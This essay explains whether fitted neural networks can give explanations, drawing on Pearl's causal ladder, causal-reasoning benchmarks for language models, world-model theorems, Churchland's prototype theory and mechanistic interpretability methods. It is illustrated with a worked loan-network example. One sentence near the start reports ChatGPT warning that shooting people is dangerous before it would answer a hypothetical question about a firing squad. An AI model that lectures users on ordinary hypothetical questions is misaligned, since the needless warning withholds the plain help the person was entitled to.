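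Pearl tested ChatGPT on a story about a firing squad. A captain gives a signal, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. Pearl asked whether the prisoner would have lived if the first rifleman had not shot. ChatGPT first warned him that shooting people is dangerous. After several more prompts, it answered that the prisoner would still have died, because the second rifleman would have fired anyway. Pearl gave this answer an A+ but denied that ChatGPT had a causal model. He said that if he asked about a problem with the same structure, such as one about inoculations, he would have to start prompting from scratch.

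In a later interview, *Free Will, LLMs & Intelligence* on the Causal Bandits Podcast, Pearl said that language models copy causal models from the people who wrote their training text, and that if no copied model matches the question, they mix several into a "salad of associations". He did not claim to know how this mixture works, and said people would have to experiment with it.

A causal model copied from someone else can still be useful. Pearl told Mackenzie that people also learn a lot about causes from books, although he thinks they start with an innate template that language models lack. His revision does not apply to a lender's network trained only on application forms and repayment records, because these contain no causal claims to copy.

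### Causal parrots

If language models only repeat causal claims, they should fail when the answer isn't in their training text. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) makes this idea precise by calling one causal model "meta" with respect to another if observing the first is enough to answer questions about interventions on the second.

Their example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which they attribute to wealth. In a simplified version, three fair coins are flipped for each country. Chocolate consumption is high if coins 1 and 3 both land heads, and there are many laureates if coins 2 and 3 both land heads. Coin 3 represents wealth. A quarter of all countries have many laureates, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate. Making a country eat more chocolate would leave its chance of having many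 laureates at a quarter.

The meta model has a single variable, whose value is a diagram with arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to laureates. Anyone who sees the diagram can work out, without doing an experiment, that giving people chocolate won't produce more laureates. An encyclopedia article about the correlation can serve the same purpose. But articles can be wrong, and a language model learns the false claims along with the true ones.

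Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only if the fact was in its training data and giving that answer minimises its training error. They test how well models answer causal questions instead of proving the conjecture or checking the training data, and they concede that such a check would be extremely hard.

In one test, the models read statements such as "A causes B" and "B causes C" and had to say whether A causes C. The longest chains had ten variables, and some questions shuffled the statements or asked about only part of the chain. GPT-3 answered 45% of the 20 questions correctly, Luminous 50%, OPT 20% and GPT-4 100%. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-3 reached 100% and Luminous 75%, but a model that always answered "yes" would also have scored 75%.

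GPT-3 scored 61% and GPT-4 scored 92% on 36 questions about everyday physics, such as what we can infer about a table when a ball rolls off it. Zečević and colleagues warn that GPT-4's training data may have included the questions from both tests, because an earlier version of their paper was online.

They also asked the models to reconstruct six published causal diagrams by answering questions such as "Does X cause Y?" about each pair of variables. This requires only recalling facts, yet GPT-4 did about as badly as GPT-3. For a diagram of five variables related to cancer, both models' diagrams differed from the accepted one by about seven arrows on average. Rewording the question could also change GPT-3's diagram considerably.

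Another result fits the conjecture less well. Six questions used causal chains of invented words such as "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg". GPT-4 answered all six correctly, and GPT-3 none. Because the words were invented, GPT-4 can't have been repeating facts about them. It may have learned from text how people reason about chains of causes, but it applied that pattern to a new case, which is more than repetition. Six short questions are not much evidence, though, and following a chain of stated causes is easier than discovering one.

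Good tests of causal reasoning are hard to design. Other researchers had reported that models scored high on a well-known collection of cause-and-effect pairs, such as altitude and temperature. Zečević and colleagues object that the models were given only the names of the variables, not the measurements, so they could answer from memory. The collection's compilers also don't guarantee that all its answers are correct.

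For similar reasons, Pearl told the Causal Bandits Podcast that he prefers the firing squad example, which has four variables and a known answer. The host described a benchmark that generates many such stories with known answers on each rung, and said that language models did much worse when the stories used letters instead of everyday objects. Zečević and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind in their smaller test. The four models they tested date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores don't measure how well current models reason about causes.

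### Learning to experiment

A system that can act can also learn about causes by experimenting. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether an agent could learn how to experiment from records of experiments done by others. Their agent was a neural network trained only to imitate the recorded actions of an expert program.

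In each round, the agent faced five variables, A to E, connected by a new set of causal links. It had five turns to set variables and observe the results, and then had to make a specified variable as large as possible. During training, D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the tests D was on the strongest causal path to E. The agent discovered this through its own experiments and earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the best strategy than to simpler rules, such as following correlations or repeating the intervention that had given the highest value.

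Lampinen and colleagues also found that the agent had to intervene during the test, because watching the variables wasn't enough. This agrees with Pearl's ladder. In the savings example, an agent could pick 100 people at random from the whole population, give savings to those who have none, and count how many of the 100 then pay on time. It should expect about 80 if savings are the cause and about 50 if they are not.

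Lampinen and colleagues report a similar result for a language model trained only to predict the next word. The model could apply intervention strategies to new cases when its prompt contained a few examples of experiments with explanations. So a statistical fit can learn how to discover causes if its training data include records of experiments and it can then run its own.

### What a successful agent must have learned

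Some theorems show that agents with certain abilities must have learned a model of their environment. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes good decisions even after interventions have changed its environment. They prove that one can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's decisions. The fewer mistakes the agent makes, the more accurate the model is, and if the agent always decides optimally, the model is exact.

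The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose a lender gains £3 from each borrower who pays bills on time and loses £2 on each who doesn't, so lending is profitable if more than 40% pay on time. The lender learns that everyone will receive savings with probability p, and that otherwise a computer failure will make everyone pay late.

If savings cause people to pay on time, the share who pay on time will average 0.8 × p, so a lender who decides optimally will start lending when p passes 0.5. If savings have no such effect, the share will average 0.5 × p, and the lender will start only when p passes 0.8. An observer who doesn't know how savings affect payment can find out by seeing at what value of p the lender starts. Dividing 0.4, the share at which the lender starts in both cases, by that value gives P(Y=1|do(X=1)), which is 0.8 in the first case and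 0.5 in the second.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI that made equally good decisions under the same conditions would need the same knowledge.

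The theorem applies only to an agent that can cope with a large set of changes, including interventions on every relevant variable in its environment. The agent's decisions also must not change the environment in ways that affect the outcome. This rules out games like chess, although Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove the restriction. The theorem also doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. If the training data don't reveal whether savings cause people to pay on time, no training method can reliably produce a lender that copes with the charity's gift. Pearl's limit therefore still applies, but as a limit of the data rather than of neural networks as such.

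Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related theorem about agents that pursue goals over many steps. They consider environments in which an action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. If an agent can achieve every goal with up to n successive sub-goals, and its success rate is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, then one can estimate P from its choices with an error of at most

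√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and an agent that does as well as possible (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.05 when n is 201. For an agent that does only half as well as possible, the error is still at most 0.14 when n is 51.

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, a robot that has to try a stiff door 100 times could aim for it to open either more than k times or at most k times. If the door opens 70% of the time, a competent robot will aim for more than k when k is 50 and for at most k when k is 90. The value of k at which it switches is roughly the number of times it can expect to open the door. In a simulation with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though their agents failed completely at some goals.

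This theorem covers only environments the agent can fully observe. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), claims to remove that restriction. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices need not reveal anything about these probabilities.

Even an agent that achieves every long-term goal may not have a complete causal model. It has to know what its actions lead to, but not the direction of causation between two things that change at the same time. If savings and payment habits change in the same month, the agent can plan well without knowing which causes the other.

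A typical loan network meets neither theorem's conditions. It scores one application at a time instead of pursuing goals over many steps, and nobody has shown that it would still decide well after every possible change to borrowers' circumstances. It might contain a causal model anyway, but neither theorem is evidence that it does.

### Causal models of the world and causal accounts of the network

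Suppose a lender fits a network to the savings survey, and the network outputs 0.8 for people with savings and 0.2 for people without. Changing the input from "no savings" to "savings" then raises the output, whichever way causation runs among people. This is a causal fact about the network, and anyone who can run it can check this.

Counterfactual questions, the top rung of Pearl's ladder, are also much easier to answer for a network than for a person. Nobody can repeat Ana's month with savings in her account, but an engineer can rerun her application through the same network, changing a single number in the input or in a hidden unit and keeping everything else the same. Pearl's argument therefore limits only what we can learn about borrowers from the network, and we can still study the network itself this way.

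Conversely, a hospital might extract from a medical AI a correct account of how a treatment affects a disease and still not know why the AI classed a particular patient as low-risk. Richens and colleagues extract a model of the world from an agent's choices without looking at its activations, but they point out that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this model, for example to plan.

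## The view that explaining is a kind of classification

In *On the Nature of Explanation*, Paul Churchland (1989) proposed that people who come to understand why something is so have classified it, much as a trained network classifies its inputs. He rejected the assumption that explaining takes more than classifying, such as combining symbols or consulting a causal model. Critics who deny that a fitted network can explain anything usually make this assumption.

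McCauley (1993), in *Brainwork*, a mostly admiring review of the book that contains the paper, notes that Churchland began by asking what happens in a person who understands, whereas other philosophers had asked what relation between sentences makes some of them an explanation of another. The two questions can have different answers, because a student can recite a correct explanation of an eclipse without understanding it. Virtually all philosophers accept this, according to *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences*, and they widely agree that the student lacks the ability to reason with the explanation.

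Theories about sentences also explain little about animals. In *チャーチランドの神経計算論的理論観*, a critical study of Churchland's view of theories, Fujiwara (藤原, 2022) points out that Churchland wanted one account of thinking for both people and creatures without language.

### Mines and rocks

One of Churchland's examples is a network that Gorman and Sejnowski built in the 1980s to tell undersea mines from rocks. It receives a sonar echo as a list of numbers and outputs "mine" or "rock". Each echo produces a pattern of activation across the hidden units, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each hidden unit. Training divides this space into a region for mines and a region for rocks. The middle of the mine region is the prototype. Typical mine echoes produce points near it, and unusual ones produce points closer to the region's edge. The prototype need not match any echo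 the network has received.

An invented version with two hidden units shows how a match works. Suppose the mine prototype is (0.9, 0.1), the rock prototype is (0.2, 0.8), and a new echo produces (0.8, 0.3). Its distances from the prototypes are

mine: √((0.9 − 0.8)² + (0.1 − 0.3)²) = √0.05 ≈ 0.22

rock: √((0.2 − 0.8)² + (0.8 − 0.3)²) = √0.61 ≈ 0.78

The new point is much closer to the mine prototype, so the echo counts as a mine. In Churchland's terms, the echo has activated the mine prototype, even though it did not produce exactly (0.9, 0.1).

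Churchland regards perceptual recognition, categorisation and explanatory understanding as "essentially the same kind of computational achievement". A biologist who recognises squiggles under a microscope as mitochondrial DNA understands at once why they play no central role in meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. Churchland thinks this is why understanding often comes all at once, even in difficult science.

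All of this can be true of a network that is only a statistical fit. *Visual and Non-Visual Analysis in Archaeology*, which cites Churchland, describes a neural network as "nothing more than a complex and intrinsically nonlinear statistical classifier". Such a classifier learns the typical features of its examples by extracting what they have in common. If Churchland is right, people also rely on typical features learned from examples when they understand something, so calling a network "only a statistical fit" is no longer an objection.

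Correct answers alone don't show that a system has prototypes, though. On the same sonar data, a program with only a list of labeled echoes gave each new echo the label of the most similar one and was right 82.7% of the time. Three trained people scored between 88% and 97%.

### What a match adds to a label

If understanding is classification, then classifying something has to give people more than a name for it. Churchland argues that it does, because a prototype contains far more information than the input that activates it. He estimates that a typical prototype in the brain has at least a hundred million elements. Someone who sees what looks like a piece of string sticking out of a bush may recognise it as a mouse's tail, and then knows roughly what the rest of the animal looks like and how it will behave. Jupiter's stripes make sense to someone who sees the planet as a rotating body of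 soft material.

A network can fill in missing information in a similar way, which Churchland calls vector completion. Suppose noise wipes out the second number of the new echo and leaves only 0.8. This is 0.1 away from the mine prototype's first number and 0.6 away from the rock prototype's, so the network can still classify the echo as "mine" and fill in the mine prototype's second number, 0.1.

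What a match adds therefore depends on what the prototype contains. A sailor who recognises a mine knows that it may explode and sink the ship. The sonar network's prototype captures only what the echoes of mines have in common, because the network received no information about explosives or ships. It classifies mines about as well as a sailor might, but on Churchland's own account it understands much less about them.

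Churchland uses prototypes for much more than objects like mice and mines. Some represent general kinds of physical system, such as the rotating body, and others represent sequences of events, such as one object hitting another. McCauley reports that Churchland extends the account to practical, moral and even philosophical knowledge. Churchland thinks new theories often arise when someone applies an old prototype to a new subject. For example, Christiaan Huygens already understood sound as waves, and then came to see light the same way.

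McCauley objects that this describes Huygens's achievement without explaining how he managed it. Churchland says that light activated Huygens's wave prototype because of the context in which he considered it, and that he supplied this context largely by himself. McCauley asks how a scientist comes to supply the right context, and how a network could distinguish the thing to classify from the context in its input. Churchland's account needs an answer because many scientific explanations depend on finding a prototype that nobody had thought of using.

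### Good and bad matches

People can misclassify cases, so Churchland also gives criteria for a good explanation. The prototype should represent the general type in rich detail, and the input should activate it without much ambiguity. The prototype should also be correct compared with the others currently available, and it should belong to the most unified set of prototypes possible.

In the sonar example, an echo at (0.55, 0.45) would fail on ambiguity, since it is about 0.49 away from both prototypes. The criterion of correctness is harder to apply. Suppose the new echo, at (0.8, 0.3), comes from an oil drum, and a better-trained network has an oil-drum prototype only 0.1 away, at (0.8, 0.4). The original network has no such prototype, so "mine" is its best match. If "available" means available to that network, "mine" is correct by Churchland's criterion, even though the object is an oil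 drum. McCauley describes Churchland as a pragmatist, who judges knowledge by how well someone continues to perform rather than by whether internal sentences match the facts. A sailor who keeps avoiding oil drums because he takes them for mines performs fairly well, but still doesn't understand what is in the water.

Churchland supports the criterion of unity with evidence from networks. A network with too many hidden units can handle its training examples with separate, improvised solutions, and then does badly on new cases. With fewer hidden units, it has to find features that many examples share. McCauley considers this one of the strengths of Churchland's work, because it gives a reason other than beauty to prefer simple and unified explanations.

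### Laws, patterns and prototypes

Churchland's account has a lot in common with those of Hempel, Friedman and Kitcher, whom he cites. All four explain a particular case by placing it under something general. Hempel would explain Jupiter's stripes by deriving them from laws about rotating fluids and facts about Jupiter, whereas Churchland would explain them by recognising Jupiter as a rotating body, a type we already know to form bands. Churchland also wants explanations to unify different phenomena, much as Friedman and Kitcher do, and Huygens's treatment of light and sound as waves meets both standards.

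The main difference is that Hempel and Kitcher describe arguments, which consist of sentences, whereas a prototype is a pattern of activation that may not correspond to any sentence. A prototype can also fit a case more or less well. Ostriches make a law that all birds fly false, but they still match the prototype of a bird, though poorly, and someone who recognises an ostrich as a bird can work out that it probably lays eggs.

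McCauley says that Churchland counts both deriving something from causal laws and perceptual recognition as ways to reach explanatory understanding. This makes Churchland's account more general than Hempel's, but it also means that cases showing that Hempel's conditions are too weak may be a problem for Churchland's account too.

### Sleeping drugs, flagpoles and barometers

Someone who says that a pill sends people to sleep because it is a sleeping drug has classified the pill correctly but explained nothing. Churchland can reply that the match isn't rich enough, since "sleeping drug" here means only "drug that sends people to sleep". A pharmacist's prototype might also include that such drugs are dangerous with alcohol and work less well after a few weeks. The pharmacist would learn a lot about the pill from this richer match, but not why it sends people to sleep, unless the prototype also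 included how such drugs act on the brain.

The flagpole raises a different problem. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. Given the sun's position, we can derive the length of the shadow from the height of the pole, or the height from the length. Both derivations use the same laws, so Hempel's conditions allow both. The pole's height does explain the shadow's length, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

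Suppose a network that completes patterns has learned from many examples how an object's height, the sun's position and the length of the object's shadow go together. Given the height and the sun's position, it fills in the shadow's length, and given the shadow's length and the sun's position, it fills in the height. In both cases it activates a familiar pattern and supplies the missing part, and nothing in this process marks one direction as explanatory.

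A falling barometer predicts a storm without explaining it. Low air pressure causes both the storm and the falling needle, so pushing the needle down by hand won't bring rain. Someone's prototype of a stormy afternoon may include a falling barometer, dark clouds and rain, so that the barometer alone is enough to activate the rest. This is a very good way to predict rain, but it doesn't identify the cause.

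### Causal prototypes

Churchland has a reply to these cases, because he also allows prototypes for causal processes. Fujiwara explains that in Churchland's 2012 book *Plato's Camera*, such a prototype is a path through the activation space instead of a single point. The network's state moves along the path as the process unfolds, so the prototype can represent a typical collision from the approach to the rebound.

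An invented example shows how much this helps. Let three numbers stand for air pressure (1 if high), the barometer (1 if high) and rain (1 if it is raining). Simplified, an approaching storm follows this path:

(1, 1, 0) → (0, 1, 0) → (0, 0, 0) → (0, 0, 1)

The pressure drops, then the barometer needle falls, and then it rains. Unlike the prototype of a stormy afternoon, this path has a direction, which shows that the rain did not cause the needle to fall. But the pressure and the needle both fall before the rain, so the path doesn't show which of them causes it.

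The network would need other sequences to find out. If someone pushes the needle down on a fine day, the path is (1, 1, 0) → (1, 0, 0), and no rain follows. If the needle is stuck and the pressure drops, the path is (1, 1, 0) → (0, 1, 0) → (0, 1, 1), and it rains anyway. A network that had learned from all three sequences could predict rain from the pressure and ignore the needle when the two disagree. The flagpole is harder because its shadow changes at almost the same instant as its height. The network would need to learn that sawing off the top of the pole shortens the shadow, but moving the shadow with a second lamp doesn't change the pole.

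So the reply still requires causal knowledge. A causal prototype handles the barometer case only if it represents what would happen under an intervention, which is the second rung of Pearl's ladder, and a network can't learn this merely by storing its observations as paths. Churchland can still maintain that people store and use causal knowledge as prototypes, and the barometer case doesn't count against that. His theory then describes how a mind might hold a causal explanation, but it needs an account like Pearl's to specify what makes the explanation causal.

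### Do people explain this way?

Churchland took the idea of a prototype from psychology, and the evidence that people classify by prototypes is fairly good. Fujiwara describes a 1975 experiment by Rosch and Mervis in which one group listed the features of members of a category and another group judged how typical each member was. The more features a member shared with the others, the more typical people thought it was. This supports a claim about how people classify things, but the experiment didn't test whether they also use prototypes when they explain a planet's stripes or a late payment.

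McCauley complains that Churchland and his wife Patricia, also a philosopher, were slow to admit how much their project depends on psychology. Research on these networks owes as much to psychology as to neuroscience, and much of the evidence that they resemble people comes from psychological experiments. McCauley also points out that Churchland doesn't say exactly how similar two brain processes must be to count as the same kind. Without such a standard, "explaining is a kind of classification" may mean only that both involve patterns of activation, as everything in a brain or neural network does.

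### The same prototype in different networks

Two people can understand the same explanation, so Churchland needs a way to say when different brains or networks have the same prototype. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that he had none. In their view, we can't compare two activation spaces until we know what each dimension stands for. Each network may learn different hidden units, so an activation of 0.9 may stand for unrelated things in two networks.

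Churchland's answer is to compare the distances between prototypes. Suppose a second sonar network works like the invented one, except that its two hidden units have swapped roles. Its mine prototype is (0.1, 0.9) and its rock prototype is (0.8, 0.2). These coordinates differ from the first network's, but the distance between the prototypes is about 0.99 in both. Churchland thinks prototypes get their meaning from such relations, so the hidden units need no meanings of their own. Similarly, a dot on a map stands for a particular town because of where it lies among the other dots and lines.

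For networks that are similar but not identical, Churchland gives a measure:

similarity = 1 − average of |L1 − L2| / (L1 + L2)

Here L1 is the distance between two prototypes in one network and L2 is the corresponding distance in the other. Suppose both networks have prototypes for mines, rocks and oil drums. In both, mines and rocks are 1.0 apart, and rocks and drums are 0.8 apart. Mines and drums are 0.6 apart in the first network but 0.4 apart in the second. The three fractions are 0, 0 and 0.2, which average about 0.07, so the similarity is about 0.93. Laakso and Cottrell (2000) offered a similar method, which tests whether inputs that lie close together in one network's space also lie close together in the other's.

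These methods answer the objection that nobody can compare the spaces at all. They also weaken the demand that individual hidden units mean something, since networks with different units can have the same arrangement of prototypes. But the distances between prototypes don't settle what a line through the activation space represents. Fujiwara notes that a line that arranges sea creatures by the way they swim may equally well arrange them by their centre of gravity.

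The philosopher Jesse Prinz thought the features had to matter too. People can list the features they connect with a concept, and these lists predict how they use it. They can also imagine changing one feature at a time, such as by picturing a dog without ears. Churchland holds that such features may affect how someone recognises a dog without being part of what the concept means. A colour-blind person and a person with normal vision can share a concept of flamingos, although they recognise them by different features.

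Fujiwara argues that this separation fails when the subject is explanation. Two visitors to an aquarium see a creature swimming on its back and wonder why. Both recognise it as a horseshoe crab, and their activation spaces arrange sea creatures in the same way. But the first visitor's space also has a dimension for how animals swim, which the second visitor's lacks, so only she can work out that horseshoe crabs swim on their backs. By Churchland's test, both visitors have the same theory of sea creatures and have activated the same prototype, yet only the first can explain what they saw.

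Churchland might add a condition, such as a link from the horseshoe-crab prototype to one for swimming upside down. Fujiwara replies that Churchland would then have to say which links count. If one visitor also regards horseshoe crabs as food and the other is afraid of them, it is unclear whether they have different theories. Fujiwara thinks the account may still work for perception, movement and perhaps some causal explanations, and that Churchland's mistake was to apply it to everything. This seems right. Activating a prototype can be a large part of understanding something, but a person must also be able to extract the relevant fact from the prototype and use it.

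### Applying Churchland to language models

Churchland developed his account for small networks, but in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), Matthew Brown, a philosopher whose dissertation committee Churchland chaired, recommends it to anyone who wants to understand language models. Brown points out that Churchland worked out his central ideas on artificial networks and hypothesized that they also applied to brains. The ideas could therefore be true of artificial networks even if brains work differently.

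An obvious objection is that the technology has changed since Churchland's early work. Brown lists deep learning, image generators and the transformer among the advances, but considers most of them unimportant for philosophy. Current models still consist of layers of units with weighted connections, and one can still describe them as turning one point in a high-dimensional space into another. Their inputs are mostly text, whereas Churchland's networks usually received images or sounds. Brown replies that human writing has a structure that a network can map, and that if the writing contains knowledge about the world, the map will contain some of it too. This knowledge is second-hand, and Churchland often criticised language as a poor medium for representing things.

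Brown argues that if Churchland is right, reasoning is the transformation of points in a space that maps the subject, and this space is the model of the world that critics say language models lack. This is his answer to the many people who say that language models don't reason because reasoning means following logical rules through ordered, sentence-like steps. He admits that his view may not survive closer examination.

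The weak point in this argument is the "if". Every network transforms points in a space, including the loan network with its two hidden units, so the quality of the map has to distinguish good reasoning from bad. Brown gives the example of a network that sorts faces into male and female. He expects its map to be accurate only if the faces in its training data are representative and the distinction is a real dimension of difference among faces. Whether a language model's map is accurate depends on that model and its training data, and can't be determined in advance from Churchland's philosophy. Brown does shift the burden of proof, however. A critic can no longer assume that a system without sentence-like steps understands nothing, since much of human understanding may not consist of such steps either.

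### Understanding the mine and explaining the answer

Even if Churchland is right that a network understands an object to some degree when it activates a rich prototype, the network still hasn't explained why it gave its answer. The sonar network has prototypes for mines and rocks but none for its own hidden units. If a naval officer asks why it classified an echo as a mine, it has no prototype to classify the question under. A sailor may likewise recognise a mine by its sound without knowing how. One could train another network to output reasons for such answers, but Churchland's account doesn't address whether those reasons would be faithful.

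Prototypes can still help someone else explain the answer. "The echo was 0.22 from the typical mine and 0.78 from the typical rock" is an outside explanation that is easier to follow than a list of weights. McCauley's review bears on how far to trust such explanations. Churchland thinks that people react in similar ways because their activation spaces have similar regions, even if their connections differ. But he also says that the regions are enough only for short-term prediction, and that knowing how a system will change as it learns requires knowing the weights. McCauley finds these remarks in some tension, since the regions seem to explain more of a system's behaviour than Churchland sometimes admits.

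An explanation that cites the closest prototype can be wrong. Suppose the output unit of the invented sonar network subtracts the second activation from the first and outputs "mine" if the result is above zero. For the echo at (0.8, 0.3), the result is 0.5, so the network outputs "mine", and the mine prototype is also the closest. An echo at (0.5, 0.45) gives 0.05, so the network outputs "mine" again, although this point is about 0.53 from the mine prototype and only 0.46 from the rock prototype. The network never computes either distance. The weights between the hidden units and the output determine its answer, which the prototypes usually predict because they summarise where typical echoes fall.

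## The view that a fitted network can be explained as a mechanism

People who view a trained network as a mechanism want to know how its weights produce an answer. In their view, "only a statistical fit" describes how the network got its weights, but not what it computes with them.

### Where the weights came from and what they compute

Suppose three lenders use the loan network with the same weights. One got the weights by training on past loans, one wrote them by hand, and one happened to draw them at random. For the refused applicant, all three networks compute h1 = 0.5, h2 = 0 and a score of 1. So if an explanation of how one lender's network gets from an income of 3 and a debt of 1.5 to a score of 1 is true, it is true of all three. The history of the weights matters for other questions. For example, only the lender who trained the network can claim that its weights reflect how past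 borrowers behaved.

The same training procedure can also produce networks that compute their answers differently. One network might calculate each applicant's margin, while another stores a separate answer for every applicant in the training data. If both reproduce the training examples perfectly, they have the same training error, but they may give different answers for a new applicant. Knowing that both are statistical fits isn't enough to determine which network uses which method.

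Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, warn against what they call the re-description fallacy, which is trying to settle what a language model can do by pointing out that it only predicts the next token or only multiplies matrices. Both descriptions are true, but neither identifies the causal mechanism behind a prediction, which is what the dispute is about. Similarly, knowing that a pocket calculator only switches transistors on and off doesn't tell us whether it multiplies by repeated addition or looks up the answer in a stored table.

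People who think networks can be explained may also mistake a description for an explanation. One could in principle write out a language model as one enormous mathematical function, but Millière and Buckner think this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context. Someone who can trace every multiplication in a large network still has to find parts with identifiable roles and show how they work together to explain it.

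Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe the same problem for brains. Many writers have argued that neuroscientists would still be far from understanding thought even if they could record and alter every neuron at will. Researchers already have this kind of access to artificial networks, limited only by computing resources.

### The structure that training produces

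Programmers choose a network's number of layers, the number of units in each, how the units connect and how training measures error. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) distinguish this architecture from the structure that emerges during training. They recommend studying complex networks the way biologists study organisms, because the architecture doesn't reveal what the trained units do. A researcher would break the network's behaviour down into functions, find which parts of the network perform each one, and check the results by experiment.

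One example is CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text. When someone stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Highlighting the most influential part of the image would identify the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it instead of the fruit. Researchers who examined the network itself found units that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

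Kästner and Crook accept that this work takes much more time and labour than methods that explain one decision at a time, and that those methods are sometimes enough. The refused applicant who wants to know what income would have been enough doesn't need an account of the whole network. An airport that uses a network to scan for weapons has more need of one, because nobody can test the network on every possible image.

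Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a stricter standard for these accounts than matching the network's output. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if it also gives values for each layer that closely match the network's activations. For example, a program could add £20,000 to an applicant's debt and approve the loan if the applicant's income is at least the total. For debts of at most £20,000, this program makes the same decisions as the loan network. But the network subtracts debt from income and the program never does, so the program is only behaviourally faithful.

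### Testing what a hidden unit does

A researcher might hypothesize that h1 in the loan network carries the applicant's spare income, and that the network uses it to set the score. To test this, the researcher might first train a second program, called a probe, to read spare income off the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough equipment, someone might work out from the ripples what word the letters spell, but this wouldn't show that the pond represents the word.

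An interchange intervention tests whether the network uses the information. The researcher copies an activation from one applicant, the source, to another, the base:

1. Run the network on the source, who has an income of £50,000 and a debt of £10,000, and record h1 = 5 − 1 − 1 = 3.
2. Run the network on the base, the refused applicant, but replace h1 = 0.5 with 3. Leave h2 at 0.
3. Compare the new score, 2·3 − 0 = 6, with the score that the hypothesis predicts.

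If h1 carries spare income, the refused applicant should now score the same as someone with the same debt and an income of £55,000. The network gives that person a 6, so the prediction is correct.

This test does not rule out the rival hypothesis that h1 alone fixes the score, because the source also scores 6. A better base is the applicant with an income of £50,000 and a debt of £30,000, for whom h1 = 1, h2 = 1 and the score is 1. Setting h1 to 3 gives 2·3 − 1 = 5, as the original hypothesis predicts when combined with a separate penalty for debt above £20,000, whereas the rival hypothesis predicts 6.

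Researchers copy activations from real inputs so that they test values the network produces. Setting h1 to −4 would give a score of −8, but h1 cannot be negative for any applicant, so that score would not help explain any decision.

A failed prediction shows that something in the hypothesis is wrong. Suppose a researcher thinks that h2 carries the applicant's debt and that the network subtracts it. Copying h2 from the applicant with a debt of £10,000 to the refused applicant, whose debt is £15,000, should then raise the score by 0.5. The score stays at 1, because h2 is zero for both. The researcher can conclude that h2 does not carry debt in this range, but not that debt has no effect on the score, because debt also acts through h1. In a larger network, copying an activation may also have no effect because another unit carries the same information.

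### When a simpler account matches the network

The symbolic loan program approves anyone whose margin (income minus debt) is at least £20,000. The loan network doesn't compute this exact margin, but h1 is at least 1 whenever the margin is at least £20,000. So a researcher could propose that the network implements the program's rule, with "h1 is at least 1" standing for "the margin is large enough".

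Geiger and colleagues define such a match by causal abstraction. A simpler account H is an abstraction of a network L if

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that the comparison covers. Here ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the account, and τ translates the resulting state of the network into the account's terms. If i sets h1 to 3, ω(i) sets "the margin is large enough" to "yes". The network then gives the refused applicant a score of 6, which τ translates as an approval, and the program also approves the loan.

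For applicants with debts of at most £20,000, h2 is 0 and the score reaches 2 exactly when h1 reaches 1. The equation therefore holds for every value of h1 that an applicant can produce. In this range, the network implements the program's rule, although nobody wrote the rule into it. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that networks could implement symbolic systems, and causal abstraction can be used to check whether a particular network does.

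The match fails for larger debts. The refused applicant, the one with a debt of £10,000 and the one with a debt of £30,000 give nine possible combinations of one applicant's h1 with the h2 of the same or another applicant. The program's rule predicts the network's decision in eight of them. When the applicant with a debt of £30,000 keeps both activations, the rule predicts approval, but the network refuses the loan.

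Researchers call the share of correct predictions the interchange intervention accuracy, which here is 8/9, or 89%. The rule reaches this accuracy even though it leaves out the whole penalty for large debts. Adding the penalty would raise the accuracy to 100% but make the account almost as complicated as the network. A useful account of a network with millions of units has to leave something out, so researchers should report where it fails as well as its accuracy.

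The parts of the account need not correspond to single units. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that has to tell, among other things, whether two numbers are equal. One hidden unit computes max(0, x1 − x2) and another computes max(0, x2 − x1). If the numbers are 5 and 3, the units hold 2 and 0. If the numbers are equal, both units hold 0. The two activations match only when the numbers do, so the units together show whether the numbers are equal. One unit is not enough, since the second unit also holds 0 when the numbers are 5 and 3. Someone who required every hidden unit to have its own meaning would miss that the pair represents equality.

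### Tracing a decision to training examples

The refused applicant could also ask which past loans led to the refusal. This question particularly suits a statistical fit, because the network's weights depend on its training examples. The question has no answer in the case of the lender who wrote the same weights by hand.

The most direct method is to remove an example, retrain the network and see how the decision changes. Suppose the lender keeps the hidden units as they are and fits only w, the weight on h1, to past applicants with small debts. To minimise the squared error, the lender multiplies each applicant's h1 by the desired score, adds up the products and divides by the sum of the squared h1 values. If the two sums are 100 and 50, w is 2. One past applicant, Ben, had h1 = 1 and a desired score of 5. Without him, w would be 95/49, or about 1.94, and the refused applicant's score would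 fall from 1 to 0.97.

Training a large network again for every example would cost too much. An influence function instead estimates the effect of removing an example z from the trained weights:

change in score ≈ ∇s · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

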